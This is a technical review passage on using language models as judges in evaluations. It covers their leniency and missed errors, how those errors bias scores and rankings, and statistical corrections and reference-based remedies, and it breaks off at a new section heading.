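Most judges lean towards accepting an answer when they cannot tell whether it is right. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Judging the Judges* using 400 trivia questions. They kept the task simple by giving the judges reference answers and asking only for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Human markers almost always agreed with one another.

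In the researchers' simple model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P and otherwise guesses, calling the answer correct with probability L. It therefore accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − P) × L. For Mistral 7B, P is 0.70 and L is 0.87, which gives 0.30 × 0.87, or 26%. The last two columns below show the same calculation for the other judges.

| Judge | P | L | Implied false passes | Implied false fails |
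|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% | 3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that small models are more lenient than large ones, but leniency (L) does not fall steadily with size. Llama 3 70B leans further towards "correct" than Llama 3.1 8B does, though it accepts fewer wrong answers because it guesses less often. Llama 2 70B, one of the largest models, was the most lenient judge. JudgeLM, a small model trained specifically as a judge, leans towards "incorrect" and rejects about a quarter of the correct answers.

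*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of later work, also finds that leniency is common but not universal. On one set of maths problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In a different test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for maths accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Such a judge would make a generator look worse than it is, so an evaluator cannot assume that a weak judge's score is too high.

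*Judging the Judges* also examined which kinds of wrong answers two of the best judges missed among 900 answers from a small Llama model. When an answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the errors and Llama 3 70B caught 97%. When an answer was too vague, they caught only 34% and 23%. One example lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", leaving out the numbers after the last three names. Many quizmasters would accept that answer, so some of these misses reflect a looser standard more than a failure to notice the omission. The gap between the two judges was clearest on lists with too few names, where GPT-4 Turbo caught 80% of the errors and Llama 3 70B caught 60%.

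In longer work, judges also catch surface errors more easily than other errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) inserted faults into the output of research agents, which search for evidence and write reports. Several leading models were fairly good at spotting badly formed tool calls but much worse at spotting claims that the evidence did not support. Overall, the best judges scored only 45.7% on the agents' reasoning, 54.5% on their tool use and 47.5% on their reports. Most of the smaller open models did worse.

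Some judges accept replies with no content. Thakur and colleagues submitted "Yes" and then "Sure" as the answer to every trivia question, and Llama 2 70B marked many of these replies correct. They suspect that a judge with nothing to assess sometimes assesses the reference answer in its prompt instead. *Checking the Checkers* reports similar tests in which the reply was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, Qwen2.5 72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%. The most capable models accepted far fewer of these replies, but according to the review, larger judges were not reliably safer.

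### Habit or ability

*aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on judging whether chatbots are psychologically safe, argues that a judge's leniency is often a habit. Ordinary chat training teaches a model to be agreeable, while leading laboratories also train their models to grade critically and use the whole scale. If leniency is a habit, an evaluator may be able to correct it without switching to a more capable model.

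A slightly generous judge can miss most failures when failures are rare and sit at the bottom of the scale. Suppose replies scoring 1 or 2 out of 5 count as unsafe, and most unsafe replies deserve a 2. A judge that is one point too generous will give those replies a 3 and miss nearly all of them, though its average score is only one point too high. The paper proposes further training as a remedy, which worked for Vicuna-13B when it was choosing between two answers.

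Habit explains only some of the missed errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had judges flag solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut instead of the analysis the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, a Gemini judge flagged 26.4%, a Claude judge 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. The three were of similar ability, so the difference was in strictness. Most of the remaining errors were shortcuts that judges missed in problems too hard for them. Training a judge to be stricter would not help it identify which of those solutions to reject.

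### Judges that meet newer generators

A small judge trained on the answers of older generators may get worse as generators improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained each model on answers from older generators, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, then tested it on answers from newer generators, which solved 42% to 50%.

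The judges compared pairs of responses like those in JudgeBench. A verdict counted as correct only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Singh and colleagues tried three training methods, one of which combined the other two. These results are for the largest judge trained with the combined method, on questions it had not seen in training.

| Judge's training | Accuracy on older generators | Accuracy on newer generators |
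|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| On older generators' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| On newer generators' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Across all three models and training methods, judges trained on older answers lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points when judging newer ones. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, the loss was never more than 1.8 points.

Out-of-date training explains only part of this loss, because the models lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points on the maths problems even without judge training. Newer generators' answers were harder for both trained and untrained judges, as the fifteen-model experiment would predict. Training on newer answers still raised every judge's score, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and lowered scores on the older generators' answers by at most 3.3 points. Even out-of-date training was much better than none: the largest model scored 65.2% with it and 38.0%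 without any training.

Judges may struggle more with new questions than with answers from new generators. After training on newer answers, the largest judge scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on questions it had never seen. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate how well it does on a new benchmark.

A judge's measured miss rate also depends on which errors it is tested on. Researchers often use errors they inserted themselves or the mistakes of whatever models are convenient. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those a particular generator tends to make, so it recommends measuring false passes on that generator's own mistakes. The Qwen2.5 judge misses about a third of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong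 answers but more than four-fifths of Qwen3-32B's, so testing it on Llama's errors would greatly understate how many of Qwen3-32B's it misses.

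## What missed errors do to scores and rankings

The third premise is that false passes change the result of a high-stakes evaluation. The size of the change depends on the model's true score and the judge's true positive and true negative rates.

### The score a judge reports

Let b be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, p the judge's true positive rate and q its true negative rate. The judge accepts a share p of the correct outputs and a share 1 − q of the wrong ones. The observed score is therefore

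s = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

The score bias, s − b, is the share of false passes minus the share of false fails:

s − b = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the correct outputs from each of two hypothetical models, A and B, but rejects 68% of A's wrong outputs and only 17% of B's. These rejection rates are the rates at which the Qwen2.5 judge caught errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, respectively.

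| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score (b) | 60% | 80% |
| Correct outputs accepted (bp) | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Wrong outputs accepted ((1 − b)(1 − q)) | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Observed score (s) | 69.8% | 92.6% |
| Score bias | +9.8 points | +12.6 points |

Model B is wrong 20% of the time, but its score implies an error rate of 7.4%. A developer that releases models only when they fail less than 10% of the time would release it.

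The judge still correctly ranks B above A. But suppose a third model, C, is correct 85% of the time and makes errors that are as easy to catch as A's. Its observed score is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.32, or 85.6%. That is seven points below B's observed score, although C's accuracy is five points higher.

Score bias can also be negative. The judge in the first section's table accepted 830 of 1,000 outputs when 900 were correct, so it scored the model seven points too low. For a judge with fixed rates, the bias is positive when b is below (1 − q)/(2 − p − q) and negative when b is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, which overrates models whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above it.

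If p and q are the same for every model, the formula can be rewritten as s = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b. As long as the judge is better than chance, the observed score rises steadily with the true score, so the ranking is correct given enough outputs. But the gaps between models shrink. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.68, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12.6.

A ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between the models being ranked. They often do, because judges miss a larger share of the errors that better models make.

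### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can reverse a ranking. Their judge answers each question itself, choosing between two possible answers, and accepts any output that matches its choice. It is strictly worse than every model it scores, meaning that whenever the judge is right, all the models are right too.

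Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge is right on 70% of the questions, and every model is also right on those. On the other 30%, the judge picks the wrong answer, so a model gains the point only if it is also wrong. A model's observed score is therefore 70% plus its error rate.

| Model's true score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% |

The judge's true negative rate is zero for all three models, because every wrong answer they give matches the judge's own. Its true positive rate falls as the models improve, because they more often answer correctly where the judge is wrong.

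Real models are not ordered this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that a better classifier is usually right almost everywhere a worse one is. They tested the effect on real answers using MMLU. Its questions have four options, so two models can give different wrong answers, which makes a complete reversal of the ranking less likely. They used answers from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which gets 79% of MMLU right, as the answer key for ten leading models. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Llama was among the ten, so it unavoidably scored 100% against its own answers.

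The researchers then replaced Llama with an artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked one of the wrong options at random. This judge preserved the ranking almost perfectly because its error rates were the same for every model. Llama was right far more often, but its mistakes overlapped more with some models' mistakes than with others'.

### Why high agreement is no protection

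A judge can make very different errors at the same agreement rate, the figure evaluators usually report to defend a judge. Suppose a judge evaluates two models and agrees with ground truth on 95% of each model's outputs. The first model is correct 90% of the time, and all the judge's mistakes on it are false fails, so it scores 85%. The second is correct 82% of the time, and all the judge's mistakes on it are false passes, so it scores 87% and ranks above the better model.

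If a judge's agreement rate is r, a model's score can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. The judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points at 85% agreement, GPT-4's figure on MT-Bench. For two models that are two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each. This is the worst case, where every mistake raises one model's score or lowers the other's. That will seldom happen with two similar models, but an evaluator who knows only the agreement rate can't rule it out.

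A judge can be useless even if it has high agreement with ground truth and no score bias. If a model is correct 90% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of outputs at random, the observed score matches the model's true accuracy, and the judge agrees with ground truth 82% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are correct, and it would also give 90% to a model that was correct half the time.

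This judge's balanced accuracy is only 50%, no better than chance. Dorner and colleagues prove that balanced accuracy, unlike agreement, puts a lower bound on how much information the verdicts contain about the true scores.

### Recovering the true score

An evaluator who knows p and q can solve the formula for b:

b = (s + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For model B, this gives (0.926 + 0.17 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.17 − 1) = 0.096/0.12, which is 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

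The small denominator makes the estimate sensitive to errors in the observed score. If the observed score is 93.6% instead of 92.6%, the estimate becomes 0.106/0.12, or 88.3%, a change of more than eight points. For model A the denominator is 0.63, so the same one-point error moves the estimate by only 1.6 points.

The evaluator must also estimate p and q from outputs that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates distort the result even more. Taking p as 0.93 instead of 0.95 raises the estimate for B from 80% to 96%. Taking q as 0.20 instead of 0.17 raises it to 84%. Errors in p matter more here because most of B's outputs are correct.

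Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen outputs from B, and the judge grades an unlimited number of others. By the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the estimate then has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Ignoring the judge and using only the share of the 200 outputs that people marked correct would give a margin of about 5.5 points. For model A, the margins are about 7.5 points with the judge and 6.8 without it, so even there the human labels alone are slightly more precise.

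The paper works out when inverting the formula beats using the labels alone. If p and q are equal, both must be above 85.4%. At exactly 85.4%, inverting the formula does no better than the labels alone, and it matches them only for a model that is correct half the time. With both at 90%, it does better for true scores between 17% and 83%, and with both at 95%, for true scores between 6% and 94%. None of seven recent judges met the condition when predicting human votes on Chatbot Arena, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

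### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a different correction that avoids the small denominator. The evaluator measures the bias in the judge's scores on a few labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's score on many unlabelled ones.

Suppose people find that 160 of 200 outputs from model B are correct. The judge accepts 152 of those 160 and 33 of the 40 wrong ones, so its score is 92.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. The judge's score on 10,000 other outputs is 92.6%, and subtracting 12.5 points gives an estimate of 80.1%. A one-point error in the judge's score on the large set now moves the estimate by one point instead of eight.

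The corrected estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored. But measuring the judge's bias on only 200 outputs leaves it uncertain. For model B, this uncertainty is so large that the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than one based on the labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, according to how informative its verdicts are:

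estimate = true score on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled outputs − judge's score on labelled outputs)

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0, it ignores the judge. With the best λ and plenty of labels, the estimate is never less precise than the labels alone. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, each label is worth as much as

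1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge.

The same judge helps much more with the weaker model, A, than with the stronger one, B. For model A, the best weight is about 0.72, and 200 labels with the judge are as useful as about 365 without it. For model B, the best weight is about 0.28, and 200 labels with the judge are as useful as about 207 without it.

### The corrections on real models

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three opponents. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated a random tenth of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pair, as labels. They repeated this 1,000 times with different samples and checked how often each method's 90% confidence interval contained the true win rate.

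For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the interval from the raw verdicts never contained the true rate. The intervals from inverting the formula always did, but only because they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate close to the promised 90% of the time. That is a clear improvement over inversion, but 40 to 50 votes alone would give an interval of roughly 25 points, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing in samples this small.

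GPT-5.2, the stronger judge, predicted the votes better than GPT-4o-mini for one opponent, worse for another and about equally badly for the third. These comparisons rest on very few labels, though.

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them to correct another model's score saves labels, but it can make the score less accurate. With the invented models, applying A's rates to B gives an estimate of 96.2%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 92.6%.

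Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral's balanced accuracy was about 55% on Gemma 3's answers and 69% on Qwen's.

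| Method | Gemma's lead, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma's lead, judged by Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and inversion with shared rates made the mistake two to three times larger. In both cases, the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong winner. Inversion with separate rates gave intervals too wide to be useful, from about −64 to +53 for Mistral. Only PPI++ picked the right model, but it exaggerated the lead.

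Biology was the harder of the two subjects Fiedler examined in detail, and the problem was milder in the other subjects. In maths, the models were within 0.3 points of each other, but the raw verdicts gave Qwen a lead of about four points. With PPI++, the estimated gap was less than one point.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* still favors inversion because prediction-powered inference can be biased when evaluators reuse old labels and the labelled outputs are correct more often than the new ones. Inversion stays accurate in that case as long as p and q are unchanged, but they do change when the new outputs come from a better generator. It is safer to label a fresh sample of each model's own outputs. This makes prediction-powered inference valid and removes the advantage of inversion, but evaluators have to pay for labels again with every new model.

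### At best, half the labels

Prediction-powered inference works with any judge, so an evaluator without a stronger model can still combine a weak judge's verdicts with a small set of labels. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

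For example, an evaluator without a judge needs about 1,540 labels to estimate a true score of 80% to within two points. With a judge no better than the model, the evaluator still needs at least 770 labels, according to the theorem.

The proof assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the labelled outputs are a random sample, and that the correction uses only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with ground truth on at least 50% of outputs, but on no higher a percentage than the model's true score. This is a natural comparison when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Model B meets the condition because the judge agrees with ground truth on 79.4% of its outputs and B is correct on 80%.

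The first part of the proof shows that no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so the gain is at most 1/(1 − ρ²). The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half for all values of p and q that the assumptions allow.

An example shows where the one half comes from. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the true verdicts, which is r(1 − r) for outputs that are correct with probability r. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 outputs right, the variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

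Suppose the judge also makes 20 mistakes. If they are all false passes, it accepts everything, and the evaluator learns nothing. The judge is most useful if it instead catches all 20 wrong outputs and rejects 20 correct ones. The 960 accepted outputs are then all correct and need no labels. The 40 rejected ones are half right and half wrong, so each has a variance of 0.25, which extra verdicts from the same judge do not reduce. Averaged over all 1,000 outputs, the variance is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, about half of the original 0.0196.

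That is the best case for a model that is correct 98% of the time. In a step of a related proof, Dorner and colleagues obtain a limit of 2b, so for a model with a true score of 80%, each label is worth at most 1.6 labels. With the strictly worse judge that reversed the ranking, the limit is only 1.125, which saves at most one label in nine.

### What a better judge changes

The same analysis shows how much a stronger judge could help. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, each label is worth at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit to 4, and one that makes a tenth as many raises it to 20.

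These are ceilings, and a judge may fall well short of them. In the example with 980 correct outputs, if the judge made only ten mistakes, all false fails, each label would be worth just under 3. For model A, the judge makes about 40% as many mistakes as the model, so the ceiling is about 5, but each label is worth only 1.8.

Dorner and colleagues used real answers from several benchmarks to calculate how much a judge's verdicts could, at best, increase the value of a label. On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, each using its own answers as the key. Their verdicts less than doubled a label's value, and often added much less, except when the leading models scored Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Even GPT-4 scoring the weaker Llama 3 70B did not double it. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts came close to doubling the value of expert votes for some of the six models but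 never did. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the strongest model tested could not double the value of labels when judging the weakest.

A judge only modestly stronger than the generator may not greatly reduce the number of labels needed. However, the results come from models from 2024 and earlier, and on the multiple-choice tests, judging was exactly as hard as answering.

A judge can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, each label was worth more than with yes-or-no verdicts. Each was worth slightly more than two labels when the model being judged was Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but less than two when it was the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers prove a similar limit for probabilities, but only for one method, prediction-powered inference.

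Splitting the questions by subject could help if a judge that is weaker overall is stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, it did not double the value of labels in any of MMLU's 57 subjects. When Claude and Llama judged GPT-4, Claude doubled the value of labels in six subjects and Llama in one.

Dorner and colleagues name two situations in which a judge can do much better without being a stronger model overall. One is a task that is much easier to judge than to do, such as finding a round trip through a network of points. The other is a task with enough training data to build a specialised judge. In both, the judge can make fewer mistakes than the generator, so ε is small even if the generator is the most capable model in existence. Giving the judge a reference answer can have the same effect. The researchers also point out that many applications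 use weaker models to save money, and stronger judges for those are easy to find.

### Judges with bounded error rates

The factor-two limit applies only to unbiased methods, which are right on average. It doesn't apply to methods that allow a small bias to reduce random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for evaluations with few labels.

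Their method estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using the combination that makes the observed verdicts most likely. With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so the researchers confine each one to a range that the labelled outputs support. If the judge accepts 19 of 20 correct outputs, for example, the method rules out a true positive rate of 60%. The ranges are 75% credible intervals, which narrow as more labels are added.

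The researchers tested the method by estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca gave unsafe replies. The method cut the mean squared error of these estimates by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A second version, which groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group, cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when the fewest labels were available.

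Mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so cutting it by 30% is worth about 43% more labels, and cutting it by 9% is worth about 10% more. This helps when experts are expensive, but they are still needed. In both main tests, the judge was much larger than the model it scored, with Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca's replies, so the tests did not cover the case where no stronger judge exists.

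If the true rates lie outside the chosen ranges, the estimate is biased. Shen and colleagues show that when the rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias, so an unbiased method is more accurate once there are enough labels. When failures are rare, the most damaging error is in the rate at which the judge rejects good outputs. The same sensitivity moved model B's estimate from 80% to 96%.

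### Scoring the newest models with older ones

A laboratory testing its best model could also avoid new labels by using what is already known about older models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past releases. The researchers took problems that the best models of one half-year could all solve. They collected correct solutions from those models and from the next half-year's releases, and judges compared the solutions in pairs. The researchers already knew how well the older models did on harder problems, so they could use the comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on them.

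For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assumed each new model would match the average of the older ones. They did not get worse as the new models' lead over the older ones grew. In coding, the method also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The baseline is easy to beat because newer models are usually better, and the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Still, comparing how models solve problems can evidently reveal something about a model that is better than any of the earlier ones.

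The method failed when the newer models worked differently. In early 2025, companies released the first widely available models that reason at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 seriously underestimated these models' ability in maths. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models, against 0.24 for three ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges cut the error only to 3.37.

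This approach has the same weakness as reusing a judge's error rates. What the researchers learned from older models was accurate only while newer models resembled them, and without fresh labels an evaluator can't tell when newer models no longer do.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about live rankings. Its method combines human votes with a judge's verdicts to certify, with a stated level of confidence, which models rank in the top few places. The share of comparisons that go to human voters could fall towards zero only if the judge were perfect. Otherwise, the ranking needs a steady supply of human votes, though a good judge can reduce how many.

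## References, rubrics and tools in place of a stronger judge

The fourth premise is that nothing cheaper than a stronger judge prevents missed errors. The cheaper remedies all give a weak judge information it lacks, such as the correct answer, the source of a claim, the result of a test or another model's objections. How well they work depends on the task, because someone must be able to supply that information.

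### Reference answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. The questions included 160 new ones on business and finance and 40 on maths and reasoning from MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% that got no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the remaining responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference.

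The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the analysts when choosing the correct response in a pair, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
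| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, all four judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, so a judge could not score well on easy questions by accepting everything, as it could in Lin and colleagues' comparison. When GPT-4o saw the correct answer, its agreement on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so not knowing the answer was probably most of the problem, though hard questions may also produce pairs that are harder to judge.

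The most important comparison for the fourth premise comes from grading responses one at a time. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.54 for agreement with people on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on those it had got wrong. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, scored 0.52 and 0.13. The small judge with good references therefore agreed with people more than the large judge with poor ones, almost entirely because of the questions each judge had got wrong.

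Even when both judges had human-written references, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts more than Qwen did, whether grading single responses or pairs. The analysts saw the same references when they marked the responses, so an error in a reference could have misled both the judge and the analysts without lowering their agreement.

References that nobody has checked often contain errors. GPT-4 wrote the original references for MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of an arithmetic error. Judges with a wrong reference rejected many correct responses, and a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. GPT-4o references that people had confirmed as correct worked about as well as human-written ones, so an evaluator can have a model draft the references and pay experts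 only to check them.

Reference answers also stay useful longer than labels, because the same reference can be used to grade every model that attempts the question. They can remove the factor-two limit on how many labels a judge saves.

### The source or a better judge

A judge cannot detect some errors without the document that an answer came from. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. A judge that was given only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

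The researchers, all at the company Hosho, varied what judges saw on seven public benchmarks. On two of them, they compared three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini per word read and 10 times as much per word written. On 1,100 claims about documents, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% when they saw only the claim, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they also saw the document. Showing a judge the document raised balanced accuracy by about 20 points, while switching judges raised it by about two at most.

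This test could hardly have favoured the better judge, because a claim counted as wrong if the document did not support it, and even a strong judge cannot know what an unseen document contains. Comparing judges that all have the source is more useful, and on the other benchmark the choice of judge still mattered under that condition. The judges there had to mark the exact words that were wrong, and their F1 scores with the source ranged from 0.34 to 0.48. Without it, none scored above 0.22.

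The choice of judge also mattered when Kumar and colleagues had the generator revise its answers using the judge's complaints. On arithmetic problems, which both judges saw in full, one round of complaints from Gemini lowered the share of correct solutions by 2 points, within the margin of error, while complaints from Haiku raised it by 5.7 points. On factual questions with the source attached, the gains were 1.3 points with Gemini and 15.7 with Haiku. So missing information can cancel out a better judge's advantage, but supplying it does not make all judges equally good.

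A judge needs only a small part of the source, as long as it is the relevant part. One judge, given only the three sentences closest to each claim (about 11% of the text), found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms, or complaints about correct text. With the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

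The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Many of the results come from a single run with one judge. No person checked the automatic scoring, although the results on the 1,100 claims rely only on published human labels. The researchers wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the experiments, but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders cannot check the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 came true as stated.

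### When many answers are acceptable

Reference answers work well when a question has one correct answer. But Kumar and colleagues found that a reference made judgments worse on news summaries, which can be good in many ways. The table gives one judge's balanced accuracy on two tasks.

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
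| Reference only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Both | 61.8% | 90.3% |

Suppose an article reports that a flood closed three bridges and forced 200 people to leave their homes, but the reference summary mentions only the bridges. A new summary that mentions the 200 people is accurate, but a judge that compares it with the reference will find no support for that sentence. When the judge had both the article and the reference, it seems to have relied mainly on the reference. It flagged 70% of correct sentences as wrong, compared with 31% when it had only the article.

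On the factual questions, the reference helped the judge more than the source did. Part of that advantage is automatic, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference and the judge can easily accept it. The judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%). Each result comes from one benchmark and one judge, though the researchers got nearly the same figures when they repeated the tests.

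### How a rubric divides a verdict

A rubric replaces one hard verdict with several easier ones. One of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions concerns telephones that a company leases for two years from 1 April 2023. The company pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two, and the question asks how the lease affects its 2023 accounts. A judge that does not know the accounting rule cannot work out the right figure, but it can check whether a response does four things:

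- adds the payments to get $21,000
- spreads this sum evenly over 24 months
- charges nine months of it, or $7,875, to 2023
- records $4,875 as still owed, after the $3,000 already paid

The judge can check all four by reading the response, because the person who wrote the rubric has already applied the accounting rule. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, also divides its verdicts into many small requirements.

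Dividing the verdict has drawbacks. A response that correctly charges $875 a month for nine months might never state the total of $21,000, so a literal judge would fail it on the first item. Another response might meet all four requirements but wrongly advise the company to also list the telephones as an asset. The rubric would not penalize this error because its author did not expect it.

The way the evaluator combines the items also matters. Requiring a response to meet every item makes the judge stricter. Suppose a rubric has four items and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. The judge then wrongly fails 19% of the responses that meet all four (1 − 0.95⁴), but wrongly passes only about 4% of those that miss exactly one. Scoring the share of items met avoids this strictness, but a response with one fatal error can still get 75%.

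A rubric that describes the standard without containing the answers seems to help in a more limited way. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge explicit requirements, the source, both or neither. The requirements removed an average of 3.6 false alarms per correct answer, but only the source helped the judge find more errors. The researchers chose this analysis after a broader prediction had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

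Some evaluators have a model write the rubric. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in such a rubric constrains every later judgment. A stronger judge would not fix this if it had to follow the same rubric.

### Running the code and looking up the fact

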